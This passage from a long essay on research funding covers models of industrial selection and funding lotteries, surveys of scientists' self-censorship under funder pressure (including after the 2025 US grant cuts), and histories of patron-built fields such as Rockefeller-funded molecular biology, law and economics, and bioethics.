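Suppose each of the 20 runs 70 trials a round, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 25 percent chance of learning such a method. If the company pays for 20 more trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 450/1,500, or 30 percent. Each newcomer who learns the method can then get company money too, so the share using such methods tends to grow.

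In the simulations, the drug was worse than no treatment, but even modest company funding made the community less likely to find this out. A public funder that rewarded productivity made things worse. In the example, if it pays for another 20 trials by anyone who runs more than 75, it will choose the same five people, and the newcomer's chance rises to 34 percent. This is the Matthew effect, since the company's grant becomes a reason for a public one. The public funder did much better in the simulations when it ignored the trials the company paid for.

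Diversity has opposite effects in the two models because it means something different in each. In Zollman's model, researchers disagree about which treatment is better but measure success in the same way, so their disagreement leads to more useful data. In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers disagree about how to measure success, and some of their data are misleading. This kind of diversity did harm in the simulations even without a company, and the company had no influence when everyone used the same unbiased method.

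The result depends heavily on the simulated researchers trusting one another. They accept everyone's results and never ask why some methods keep giving different answers. Cardiologists did eventually ask, and researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that showed the danger. The model includes nothing like that trial.

The company's drug is also always the worse treatment. If a funder favoured the better one, the same process would help researchers discover it sooner. The process doesn't require a commercial motive either. A charity that sincerely believes in one approach and funds people who share its view would spread their methods in the same way, whether or not the approach was right.

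Winkle's story doesn't fit the model perfectly, because his colleagues could see what happened to him. When a funder cancels a researcher's contract, that researcher loses money, but other researchers may also learn what not to look for.

### A company that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how each researcher's method is biased, which no real company does. Later modellers removed this assumption by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that work. The company in their model starts out knowing nothing about 100 researchers. It funds some of them, sees which ones produce the conclusion it wants, and becomes more likely to fund those again. Half the time it chooses at random, so it keeps learning about the others.

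After 400 rounds, the company could still pull the community away from the truth, and this was easier when the researchers' methods differed more. In this model, a method supports the right conclusion 55 percent of the time on average. If the standard deviation between researchers is 2 percentage points, fewer than 1 in 100 have a method that tends to give the wrong answer. If it is 10 points, 31 in 100 do, so the company has many more researchers to choose from.

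Adding another funder that chose researchers at random weakened the company's influence, so methods had to differ more before the wrong conclusion prevailed. This supports funding by lottery, but the modellers didn't compare the random funder with one that judged merit. In the model, researchers produce results only when funded, and the company can afford to fund everyone it likes. The company would probably have less influence in a field where people can publish without a grant.

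### Central funders and unfamiliar projects

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017) models a single funder with no interest in any particular answer. Possible projects are places on a landscape, where height represents scientific value. Researchers propose projects and the funder chooses among them. On large landscapes, choosing partly at random did significantly better than peer review.

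*Funding Science by Lottery* supports the same idea with a simulation and makes the reasons clearer. The value of a project changes as other discoveries are made, and reviewers tend to favour what is familiar now. Randomness can offset this bias.

Suppose the first project on a familiar topic is worth 8, the next one 7, and so on as the good problems run out. Projects on unfamiliar topics are worth 4 on average, but reviewers can't judge them and rate them all at zero. If reviewers award eight grants, all eight will go to the familiar topic, for a total value of 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36. Awarding all eight by lottery among the unfamiliar projects would yield 32 on average. Awarding four by review and four by that lottery would yield 26 + 16 = 42 on average.

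After eight grants the familiar topic yields nothing more, while the lottery keeps yielding 4 per grant as long as unfamiliar topics remain. This is one way the size of the landscape could matter. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* summarises Avin as concluding that a combination of peer review and lottery is the most productive, which agrees with this example.

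The lottery's advantage in the example disappears if reviewers can tell which unfamiliar projects are good. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. Boudreau's evaluators marked down novel proposals, as this argument assumes, but Wang's conference reviewers chose better than a lottery would have, at least when judged by citations.

### How far anyone has tested the models

Several experimenters have put people into small networks and given them a puzzle to solve by trial and error. In one experiment, by Derex and Boyd, groups of six had to build technologies step by step. Groups in which everyone saw every innovation never reached the most advanced ones, while less connected groups sometimes did. Zollman interprets such experiments, including one by Mason and Watts, as evidence that limiting information can help. But according to Wu and O'Connor, Mason and Watts found that poorly connected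 groups generally did worse.

These experiments support the general idea that a group can settle on an answer too early. They can't show how much contact is too much for a research field, where people choose their own questions, argue about methods and keep working for decades. Zollman acknowledges that modellers often have to guess how people behave, and that many predictions about whole communities remain untested. Radomski and colleagues would treat the models as exploratory until someone has checked them against real science.

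Industrial selection may be easier to check than the effects of contact. A researcher would need to know which methods scientists used before anyone funded them, who then received money, and whose methods the next generation learned. Holman and Bruner could make part of this comparison for Morganroth because he had published on his methods before and after working with industry. Surveys that ask scientists whether funders have pressured them would miss the effect, because selection works even on scientists who have never felt pressure. The history of fields that private patrons built is a more promising source of evidence.

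## How many scientists censor themselves, and does funding explain it?

Some researchers notice what a funder or a powerful colleague dislikes and adjust their work to avoid it. Self-censorship means withholding a question, result or opinion because of the expected consequences, without being ordered to.

A single percentage for self-censorship usually mixes several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a researcher depends on grants from a charity that promotes a particular teaching method. She may avoid studying whether the method works. She may study it, get a poor result, and either soften her claim by calling the evidence "mixed" or withhold the result altogether. Or she may stay silent when she thinks the charity, or a colleague it pays, has made a mistake. These do different kinds of harm. Someone else can still study a topic she avoided, and a careful reader may see through a softened claim,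 but a withheld result misleads everyone who averages the published ones.

Researchers can also easily overcount self-censorship. The sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) points out in *The Chilling Effect* that all researchers shape their projects to fit funders' priorities. A scientist who likes two topics equally and picks the one with money isn't censoring herself, but she is if fear of trouble makes her drop the topic she thinks matters more. Her publication list would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask scientists for their reasons.

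### Health researchers whose grants Congress attacked

In July 2003 a Republican congressman, Patrick Toomey, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That autumn a congressional staffer sent the NIH, apparently by mistake, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for research on sexual behaviour or drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed all the grants and defended them, and no one lost funding.

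Three years later Kempner sent a questionnaire to all 162 researchers involved, asking how they had changed their research practices in response to the controversy. Eighty-two (51 percent) replied. She had already interviewed 30 of the researchers at length.

Of those who replied, 51 percent said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH proposals. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Seven percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 percent had dropped studies or not renewed them. Most considered the new wording cosmetic, and NIH staff had often recommended it. But a few said the staff suggested such large changes that an honest applicant would have had to do a different project.

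Fifty-five percent of respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34 percent thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to their belief that their precautions would work. About a tenth said they had felt proud to learn they were on the list, and some called it a badge of honour, but she found that these respondents censored themselves too.

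Kempner says her study can't show that the controversy caused these changes. She had no comparison group, and people were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. Those who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone would subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk.

There is a simple way to see how much non-response could matter. If a share *r* of the people asked reply, and a share *p* of those say yes, the true share who would say yes lies between

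*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

Of the 162 researchers, 51 percent replied, and 17 percent of those who replied said they had dropped studies, so the true figure for all 162 is between 9 and 58 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but the reply rate alone doesn't rule them out.

### Opinions that psychologists keep to themselves

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, studied a fear that has less to do with funders. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities, and 470 (about 10 percent) answered at least some questions. The sample resembled the profession in age, gender, rank and politics, but respondents may not have been typical in their willingness to speak.

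The professors read ten controversial statements, for example that gender bias is not the main reason few women work in science and engineering. For each one, they imagined the topic coming up at a conference or in another professional setting and answered, on a scale from 0 to 100, "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?" Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the statement, and individual answers covered the full scale.

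These averages measure how people expect to feel, not the percentage who censor themselves, and somebody who marks 50 may still speak up. Of the four behaviours, the question comes closest to staying silent, but it concerns silence about an idea instead of a colleague or funder.

For nine of the ten statements, professors who believed the statement were more reluctant to share their views than those who didn't. This could mislead people in a field about what their colleagues believe. Suppose 100 professors split evenly over a claim, and 40 percent of the believers speak up, compared with 80 percent of the others. A listener then hears 20 professors support the claim and 40 oppose it, and may conclude that most experts reject it. The next person deciding whether to speak hears the same imbalance, much as in an information cascade.

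The professors feared social consequences most. On the same kind of scale, they put the risk of attacks on social media at 64, ostracism by some peers at 55 and being fired at 18. Grants were mentioned only as an example in a broader item on career-damaging bias, which averaged 45. Tenured and untenured professors were about equally reluctant, with averages of 40 and 41. This is evidence against fear of dismissal as the main cause, but it is little help in judging the role of funding, since a tenured professor can still lose a grant.

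Fear of colleagues may be partly mistaken. The same professors mostly opposed discouraging research on these topics, and felt contempt for peers who campaign to have papers retracted on moral grounds. If they had known how many others agreed, some might have spoken more freely. But a few hostile colleagues are enough to justify the fear if they referee a professor's papers.

People also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists often censor research to protect themselves, to be kind to colleagues, or to keep a finding from hurting a vulnerable group. They cite surveys in which 9 to 25 percent of academics and 43 percent of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. Those figures show that academics will censor one another,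 but not which motive is most common. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) answered two critics of the article in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*.

Kindness is an important motive for self-censorship in small fields. A referee who leaves a serious criticism out of her report because the author is a friend's student may expect no punishment, and she would do the same if neither of them had a grant.

### Funders who want a different result

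Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005), in *Scientists behaving badly*, asked early- and mid-career scientists in the United States with NIH funding whether they had changed "the design, methodology or results of a study" in the past three years "in response to pressure from a funding source". The survey was anonymous, and 3,247 people replied, about half of those asked. According to a summary on a health-care blog, *"Scientists Behaving Badly" and "Unreasonable Managerial Demands"* (2005), 15.5 percent said yes.

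This figure is hard to interpret. A letter in ASM News, also called *Scientists Behaving Badly*, objected that changing a study's design is very different from changing its results. A funder that insists on a larger sample may be improving the study. Only 0.3 percent of the same scientists admitted to falsifying or "cooking" data, so most of the 15.5 percent had probably changed their plans or methods rather than their results, unless people more readily admit to something they can blame on someone else. Another 6 percent admitted to withholding data that contradicted their own earlier research, but that question didn't mention a funder.

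In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked more precise questions about single studies. They found 208 trials, published from 2007 onwards, of ways to improve health behaviour such as diet, exercise and smoking. Trial authors replied for 104 of them (50 percent). They were asked whether the funder had done any of seven things, such as "Asked to suppress certain findings as they were viewed as being unfavourable", and could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially".

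Of the 98 authors who answered these questions, 18 (18 percent) reported at least one of the seven kinds of pressure. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to see unfavourable findings published, six that it had asked them to alter their conclusions, and three that it had asked them to suppress findings. McCrabb and colleagues calculate that the true share who met any such pressure could be from 9 to 59 percent, depending on how the authors who didn't reply would have answered.

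These answers measure pressure rather than self-censorship, because an author who refused the request counts the same as one who gave in. The sample also leaves out the worst cases, in which a funder stopped a trial from being published, because all 208 trials had reached print.

Older surveys that McCrabb and colleagues cite found similar rates over longer periods. In a 2006 survey of Australian public health researchers, 21 percent had experienced suppression by a government funder within five and a half years. In a 2015 survey of Canadian government scientists, 24 percent had been asked within five years to leave certain findings out of a report.

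### American researchers after the 2025 grant terminations

The federal government is the largest single funder of academic research in the United States. In 2025 it cancelled many existing grants, and according to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), the cancellations fell disproportionately on research about LGBTQ people, diversity, vaccination policy and global warming. Newspapers also published lists of words that agencies were using to screen documents. Few funders have shown so clearly which topics they oppose, so researchers have an unusual chance to study how scientists respond.

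SciOPS, a survey project at Arizona State University, asked academic scientists whether they had taken various steps since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or careers. An article by the survey's authors, which appeared as Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, separates the answers better than most:

- Over half had reviewed or adjusted keywords in research proposals.
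- Almost half had reframed research topics.
- More than a third had abandoned plans on one or more topics.
- 43 percent had cautioned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public.

The survey was nationally representative but small, with 280 respondents according to Villiger (2026) in the newsletter *Plus*, so sampling error alone is about 6 percentage points either way. The first item also counts anyone who checked their keywords without changing them. Even so, the share who had abandoned a topic was about twice as high as in Kempner's study, even though Kempner surveyed only people whose own grants were under attack. One likely reason is that the NIH protected its researchers in 2003, whereas researchers in 2025 saw colleagues lose grants.

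Researchers worried about more than money. In autumn 2025, Ithaka S+R received 4,003 responses to a national survey of researchers. Its summary, *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*, reports that 20 percent had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29 percent in states with laws on "divisive concepts" and similar matters. Only 8 percent had lost a federal grant that year. Times Higher Education reported on a poll of 760 political scientists in 2025 under the headline *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed*.

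In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the public summaries of continuing NIH awards in 2024 and 2025. Of 5,461 summaries that contained at least one of 235 terms the NIH later screened for, 39.7 percent contained none of them a year later, compared with less than 0.1 percent in the previous year.

Most of this is probably compliance with the funder's demands rather than self-censorship. From March 2025 the NIH told its staff to request new versions of certain applications with "the DEI language removed" (diversity, equity and inclusion) before releasing the money. Xie and colleagues can't tell who made each edit, so some researchers may have gone further than the NIH asked.

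The edits often changed a project's stated aims as well as its wording. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a racial or ethnic group, and in 49 of them the aims concerning that group had changed too. It is much less clear whether the research itself changed. Of the clinical trials linked to summaries that had dropped the name of a group, 4.5 percent had ended early by September 2026, compared with 2.5 percent of those linked to unchanged summaries, and the difference could be due to chance.

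Rewording didn't protect everybody. Of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7 percent were terminated at some point, compared with 4.8 percent of all awards. Many of the terminated awards may since have been reinstated, but researchers in that area who abandoned a topic were responding to a real risk.

### Economists at universities that depend on federal money

Testing whether dependence on a funder matters requires comparing researchers who depend on it heavily with those who depend on it less. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) made this comparison for economists in *Science under Threat?*, using 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before peer review, so the dates show roughly when they wrote them.

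The team searched abstracts for 197 words that federal agencies had reportedly flagged, and used a language model to pick out the papers that used such a word in the context of gender, race or the environment. About 11 percent of the papers did. The team then ranked American universities by the share of their research spending that came from the federal government, and split them at the median. They classed a paper as highly exposed if at least half of its authors worked at universities above the median.

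If *H* is the share of exposed papers that use flagged words in this way, and *L* is the share of other American papers that do, the estimated effect is

(*H* after 2024 − *H* before) − (*L* after 2024 − *L* before).

The result was −2.7 percentage points (*p* = 0.025), or roughly a quarter of the overall rate. This measures the change in *H* relative to *L*, so the estimate would be the same if *H* fell from 11 to 10 percent while *L* rose from 11 to 12.7. If anything, the raw share at the less dependent universities did rise a little. When British papers are the comparison, the share fell by 3.0 points among the exposed American papers (*p* = 0.068) and did not change among the other American papers.

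Several checks support the idea that dependence on federal funding contributed to the drop. The drop was just as clear among papers that acknowledged no federal money, so people editing grant-funded work can't be the only cause. It also correlated with the federal share of a university's research spending, but not with the amount of federal money. Neither state politics nor university decisions to close or rename diversity offices explained it.

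The evidence is weakest when each author is classified by her own university instead of by her team. The estimate then shrinks to −1.2 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). If economists were mainly worried about their own employer's money, this version should have shown the effect too. The share of abstracts with a flagged word in any context also didn't drop, but that measure is crude because economists use "equity" for shares and "bias" for a statistical error.

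It is also unclear whether the economists avoided topics or only words. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment. But a paper counted only if it contained a flagged word, so an author who kept her question and removed the flagged words from her abstract would look as if she had dropped the topic. Rohner and colleagues therefore also had the model classify topics without using the word list. At the dependent universities, flagged words about the environment became rarer, but the frequency of papers on the subject showed no clear change, which suggests rewording. For gender and race, the two measures overlap too much to distinguish rewording from avoiding the topic.

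Rohner and colleagues interpret the results as self-censorship. Economists receive little federal money, and only 17.7 percent of the American papers acknowledged any, so most had no grant of their own to protect. They may have wanted to spare their university trouble, or an administrator may have asked them to be careful. If an administrator did ask, the pressure still came from the university's dependence on federal money, but the economists were partly following instructions.

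### Which links to funding researchers have measured

Of this work, only the study by Rohner and colleagues compares groups that depended on one funder to different degrees, before and after the funder's preferences became known. It measured dependence for universities rather than individual researchers, and the outcome it measured was mostly wording.

An Australian survey of ecologists and conservation scientists, which McCrabb and colleagues cite, made a cruder comparison. In it, 34 percent of government employees reported suppression, compared with 30 percent of those in industry and 5 percent of those at universities. This fits the idea that people have less freedom when their employer has a stake in the findings. But the survey compared employers rather than funders, and much of the suppression affected internal communication and contact with the media.

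McCrabb and colleagues also found that authors reported pressure in 28 percent of trials funded by ordinary government agencies and 19 percent of those funded by dedicated research agencies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No author with only philanthropic or only industry funding reported any, but there were few such trials, so this is weak reassurance about private donors. If ten trials had been funded by philanthropy, for example, finding no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent.

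The evidence that dependence on a funder leads scientists to avoid topics is self-reported. A quarter of Kempner's respondents said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH, yet all but eight had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said that only federal grants were large enough for their projects, so they preferred to write proposals that looked politically safe. They would plausibly have been bolder if they had had another funder to turn to, but Kempner didn't compare them with researchers who did.

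The surveys show that some funders press researchers to withhold results, but they don't show that researchers with a single funder give in more often. Silence about a colleague or a funder is the least studied of the four. None of these surveys included a question about withholding criticism of either. The closest figure is the 43 percent in the SciOPS survey who told students and collaborators to be careful in public, and it isn't broken down by funding.

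The missing evidence is a comparison of self-censorship between people with one funder and similar people with several. A survey would need a high response rate, because the people with the most to lose have the most reason not to reply. It would also miss people who had already left the field and people who had never entered it, like some of the outsiders put off by an eminent scientist.

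## What happened to fields that private patrons built?

Before the Second World War, American university scientists had few sources of research money. According to Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), government and industry spent more on science than the large private foundations did, but mostly on research they designed and carried out themselves. Foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie were therefore the main patrons of academic science, and a handful of their officers could decide which questions to fund. The foundations' archives record what those officers wanted, whom they chose and who objected.

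### How the Rockefeller Foundation began to choose projects

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards tried to avoid such decisions. Their trustees feared being accused of dictating to science, so the boards gave institutions money for buildings and endowments and left the choice of research fellows to committees of the National Research Council. One board spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in the United States. Only 1.1 percent went directly to research, and 98 percent went to nine institutions. The boards called this making "the peaks higher", and it amounted to a deliberate policy of giving more to institutions that were already strong.

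By the late 1920s the universities had outgrown the foundation's income, and it could no longer influence all of science in this way. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer, reorganised the foundation to concentrate on research and gave its officers more say. In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, took charge of its work in the natural sciences. The foundation's president, Max Mason, had been his colleague at the University of Wisconsin.

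Weaver believed that the future of physics and chemistry lay in biology. His predecessor, a plant physiologist who resigned after less than a year, had wanted to support the sciences behind agriculture and forestry. Kohler concludes that the choice of field depended largely on who happened to get the job.

### The patron as manager

Weaver favoured project grants, typically about $6,700 a year for three years. Each paid for a specific piece of work, usually applying a physical technique to a biological problem. Harold Urey's group at Columbia University got one to use heavy water to trace chemical reactions in living things. Another went to The Svedberg in Sweden for his ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them. Weaver's division also supported George Beadle's early work on how genes affect chemical reactions in cells.

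By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects. If all were of typical size, they cost about $260,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the foundation had spent annually on the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932. The Depression had reduced its income, and the trustees ended the grants that universities could spend as they liked. The foundation thus gained control over research questions while spending much less.

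At first Weaver relied on outside committees to tell him who was good. As he grew more confident, he looked for and chose candidates himself, and often discreetly influenced what they proposed. He had to follow eight disciplines and know whose opinion to trust in each. The Rockefeller Foundation's own account credits his "intensive relationship-building among researchers", and the Rockefeller Archive Center describes the result as "top-down science".

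Kohler calls this role "manager of science". Weaver set priorities for a whole area, looked for gaps and found people to fill them, though he ran no laboratory himself. He preferred fields that had already had some success and could soon have more. Nutrition research had other funders, so within it he supported only the chemistry of vitamins. Biophysics had almost no university departments or jobs, and the foundation wasn't willing to pay for them, so he left it an "orphan subject". A patron who wants visible results may therefore avoid the fields that most need funding.

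Weaver personally chose mostly physicists, organic chemists and physiologists, and left out the older leaders of American biochemistry. Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers brought outside ideas into a subfield after a leading scientist died. Weaver's money brought such people into biochemistry while its leaders were still alive, and by the late 1930s a new generation in the field could use isotopes and ultracentrifuges.

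He was still choosing people whose methods already suited his programme. This was industrial selection, although Weaver had nothing to sell.

### Critics whom the foundation invited

In 1934 Fosdick reviewed the foundation's programmes and asked outside scientists for their opinion of Weaver's. He chose Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, to chair the group, perhaps because he knew Flexner disliked the programme. Flexner warned that scientists would choose topics to get grants rather than out of real interest. He thought some projects had won support because they fitted the scheme, and he found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology and medicine. Another adviser, the biochemist Henry Dakin, asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism".

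Fosdick knew the danger, and wrote in his own report that if a foundation announces an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal" for studying it. But he regarded planning as settled policy and wrote that he had got "very little" from the advisers' reports.

He took more notice of David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and one of the foundation's trustees, who supported the programme but thought its promises about hormones and sex research too optimistic. Fosdick told Weaver to select projects more cautiously, and Weaver later gave up those subjects. Criticism had some effect on particular projects but almost none on the plan itself. Flexner could be blunt because he ran his own institute. The archives are less informative about scientists who disagreed with Weaver but hoped for one of his grants.

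### Did Weaver's programme create molecular biology?

Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that historians have repeatedly said he and the Rockefeller Foundation played a vital role in the field's early days. The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged this view in 1982. García Deister (2011) summarises the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*.

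Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the most stable sources of money for such research between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the use of physical techniques in biology. But she argued that its contribution to the birth of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s was more apparent than real. In her account, the foundation helped physics to "colonise" biology because it wanted quick progress.

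Four historians replied. One of them, Edward Yoxen, argued that the foundation had selected problems, experimental systems and methods, and so changed what counted as an explanation in biology. Another, John Fuerst, argued that the new field's questions, as well as its tools, had come from physics. If they are right, Weaver's influence could have outlasted his grants. Abir-Am answered that the foundation's officers may have held such a philosophy without turning it into a funding policy. In a later book, Kohler argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

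Some of the evidence in Kohler's 1976 article supports Abir-Am. Weaver's idea was common among biologists at the time, and geneticists were already predicting that the next advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene. Weaver admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of his support had increased the amount of research without changing its nature.

Weaver's record as a judge of people is also hard to assess. He listed the work of Niels Bohr and August Krogh among what he thought best showed his programme's deeper influence, but both had won Nobel prizes more than a decade earlier, so anyone could have picked them. He also listed Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong, and his division funded research on a radiation that dividing cells supposedly emit, which other scientists could not confirm. A few failures are reasonable when a funder takes risks,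 but without a list of the people Weaver turned down, nobody can tell whether he chose better than a committee would have.

Hindsight also makes the foundation's choice of problems look better. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off, and historians often describe it as the solution to a fundamental problem that the foundation had identified. García Deister objects to this account. Scientists reformulate problems as they work, so a patron who announced a broad enough question in the 1930s will seem to have foreseen whatever they discovered in the 1960s.

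The most plausible view is that Weaver brought new instruments and people into biology some years early, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than founding a science. The foundation paid for several of the first American ultracentrifuges, for example.

### Whether the foundation steered the science

The historian Lily Kay thought the foundation had a large influence that went beyond technique. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, her book *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) argues that leading scientists and their foundations steered biology towards "a preconceived vision of science and society". Kay quotes Mason as saying that the foundation's work on human behaviour had "the aim of control through understanding", in a passage repeated in CounterPunch's *the meaning of life* (2017).

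Weaver used similar language. In a 1934 report, he asked the trustees whether science could develop a genetics good enough to breed "superior men" and whether people could learn to "rationalize human behavior".

Much of Kay's book centres on Caltech, a university in California. The scientist who reviewed the book for Caltech's magazine rejected her argument. In Caltech's *Letters*, he made fun of the idea that the university's biologists had all been thirsting for social control, and told her that "scientists don't think that way".

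He may well be right about the scientists' motives, which are what his reply concerns, but a patron can steer a field through industrial selection without telling anyone its aims. Weaver's speeches are only weak evidence that he wanted social control, because trustees in the Depression were demanding social relevance and he had a budget to defend. When Fosdick moved sex research and hormones to another division in 1937, Weaver was relieved and turned to organic chemistry. This suggests that social control was not his main aim, since that research was the part of the programme most useful for it.

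### The phage group

Weaver's grantees worked in many laboratories and didn't form a single group. A much tighter group developed around Max Delbrück, a German physicist who came to America in 1937 on a Rockefeller fellowship and began to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Nicholas Mullins described Delbrück's group in *The Development of a Scientific Specialty* (1972).

Mullins divides the group's history into four stages. At first, a few people share an approach to a problem. They then become a network whose members exchange news and recruit others, then a cluster of teachers and students in a few places, and finally a specialty. A specialty has its own courses and jobs, so a student can enter it without knowing any of the founders.

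The phage group's most important step was a summer course that Delbrück started in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. It taught the group's methods to anyone who attended, including physicists with no biology training. A year earlier, Delbrück had persuaded his colleagues to work on the same seven phages so they could compare results.

This agreement limited what the group could observe, because all seven phages kill the bacteria they infect. Other researchers had reported bacteria that carried a phage harmlessly for generations, but Delbrück doubted it, and he could not have seen it with the agreed phages. André Lwoff in Paris, who worked with a different bacterium, established the effect around 1950 and convinced him. A group that standardises its methods can build on its own results faster, but it may need outsiders to notice what those methods miss.

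### A patron that wanted established universities to agree

Molecular biologists could win over sceptics with experiments. Claims about law or ethics are harder to prove, so patrons of fields that make them may seek acceptance by respected institutions instead. The political scientist Steven Teles describes this strategy in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect behaviour, for example whether railways cause fewer fires if they must pay for damage from their engines' sparks. The field developed largely at the University of Chicago before the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative American foundation, became one of its main patrons. The law professor Henry Manne taught economics to judges and other law professors, and later built a law school around the subject at George Mason University. The foundation helped Manne but also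 paid for programmes at Harvard, Yale and other leading law schools, whose example less prestigious schools tend to follow.

This strategy limited the patron's control. The law schools hired professors by their own standards, and an economic argument can support regulation as well as free markets. Guido Calabresi of Yale, one of the field's founders, was a liberal. Some of the field's fiercest critics had tenure at the same schools, and the foundation could not remove them.

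Harvard's acceptance of the ideas is still imperfect evidence of their quality, because Harvard accepted money along with them. If only one approach to law has a rich patron, it will have more fellowships and seminars than its rivals even if every professor judges the approach fairly.

### Eight cases for a funder with a field to build

Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons in histories like these in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which was itself building up the field of AI safety. His main conclusion was that most of the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, have been tried and "often work".

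He studied bioethics most closely. Several foundations and a federal agency paid for its first institutes around 1970. One of these, the Kennedy Institute, had 20 full-time scholars within three years, and its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics, and the new institutes had already produced a textbook for it.

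Muehlhauser thinks the patrons got lucky. The historian Robert Baker, whom he quotes, argues that American doctors' main association had refused for decades to rule on ethical questions, so courts and officials turned to the bioethicists. Doctors in Europe faced the same new technologies but had kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-rank advisers. This comparison suggests that the American association's refusal mattered at least as much as the patrons' money.

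Two of the eight cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, went badly. Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology is the building of machines from single molecules. Advocates of both appealed to the public before they had done much technical work. They also disparaged the scientists in neighbouring fields, who became their opponents. Muehlhauser finds it plausible that these conflicts stunted both fields.

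He read or skimmed published histories, looked fairly thoroughly only at bioethics, and warns that even his account of that field "might be substantially wrong". He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI and partly because good sources existed. His employer was about to use the methods he found to work, which is a reason for caution. However, he also reports that funders of the conservative legal movement succeeded because they criticised their own strategy and changed it.

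### Patrons, judges, dissenters and departures

| Field | Patrons | Outside judges of quality | Dissenters | When the patron left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | One dominant foundation before the war | Scientific advisers, whose role shrank | Kept their posts, rarely changed the plan | Government and industry were already paying |
| Law and economics | A few conservative foundations | Faculties of leading law schools | Taught at the same schools | University programmes continued |
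| Bioethics | Several foundations and a federal agency | Courts, government commissions, medical schools | Doctors lost authority over the subject | Compulsory courses kept up demand |

The Rockefeller programme ended in 1951. Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, says that industry and public research were by then pursuing its aims vigorously. Abir-Am's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) describes the change in its subtitle, as a move from "Solitary Splendor" between the wars to a "Me Too" agenda in the 1950s. The Olin Foundation closed in 2005. Its founder had intended it to close because he feared that later managers would abandon his aims.

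In all three fields, many researchers had an employer other than their patron. Weaver's grantees mostly worked at universities, which also paid the overheads of their projects. A grantee who fell out with him could lose a grant but keep her salary. Having a separate employer may have protected dissent more than the number of patrons did, but three cases are too few to tell, especially since only one of the fields had a single dominant patron.

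### The fields that nobody writes about

These histories also make field-building look easier than it is, because few people write the history of a field that never took off. Suppose a share *p* of attempts to build a field succeed, and historians write about a success with probability *a* and a failure with probability *b*. Among the attempts with a published history, the odds of success are

(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*a*/*b*).

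If a quarter of attempts to build a field succeed, and historians cover 80 percent of the successes but 10 percent of the failures, then 73 percent of the published cases are successes. A funder who reads them will conclude that the usual methods work most of the time.

Published histories could still show which kind of patronage works better. If historians neglect all failures equally, *a*/*b* is the same for fields with one patron and fields with several, so it cancels out when a researcher divides one group's odds by the other's. But the comparison needs enough failures in both groups, and two stunted fields out of eight are far too few.

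The foundations' own archives are a better place to look because they list programmes by start date, not by outcome. In the mid-1920s, for example, the Rockefeller officer Edwin Embree began a programme in "human biology" that covered heredity, race and the brain. It didn't survive the 1928 reorganisation, and Kohler gives it one paragraph.

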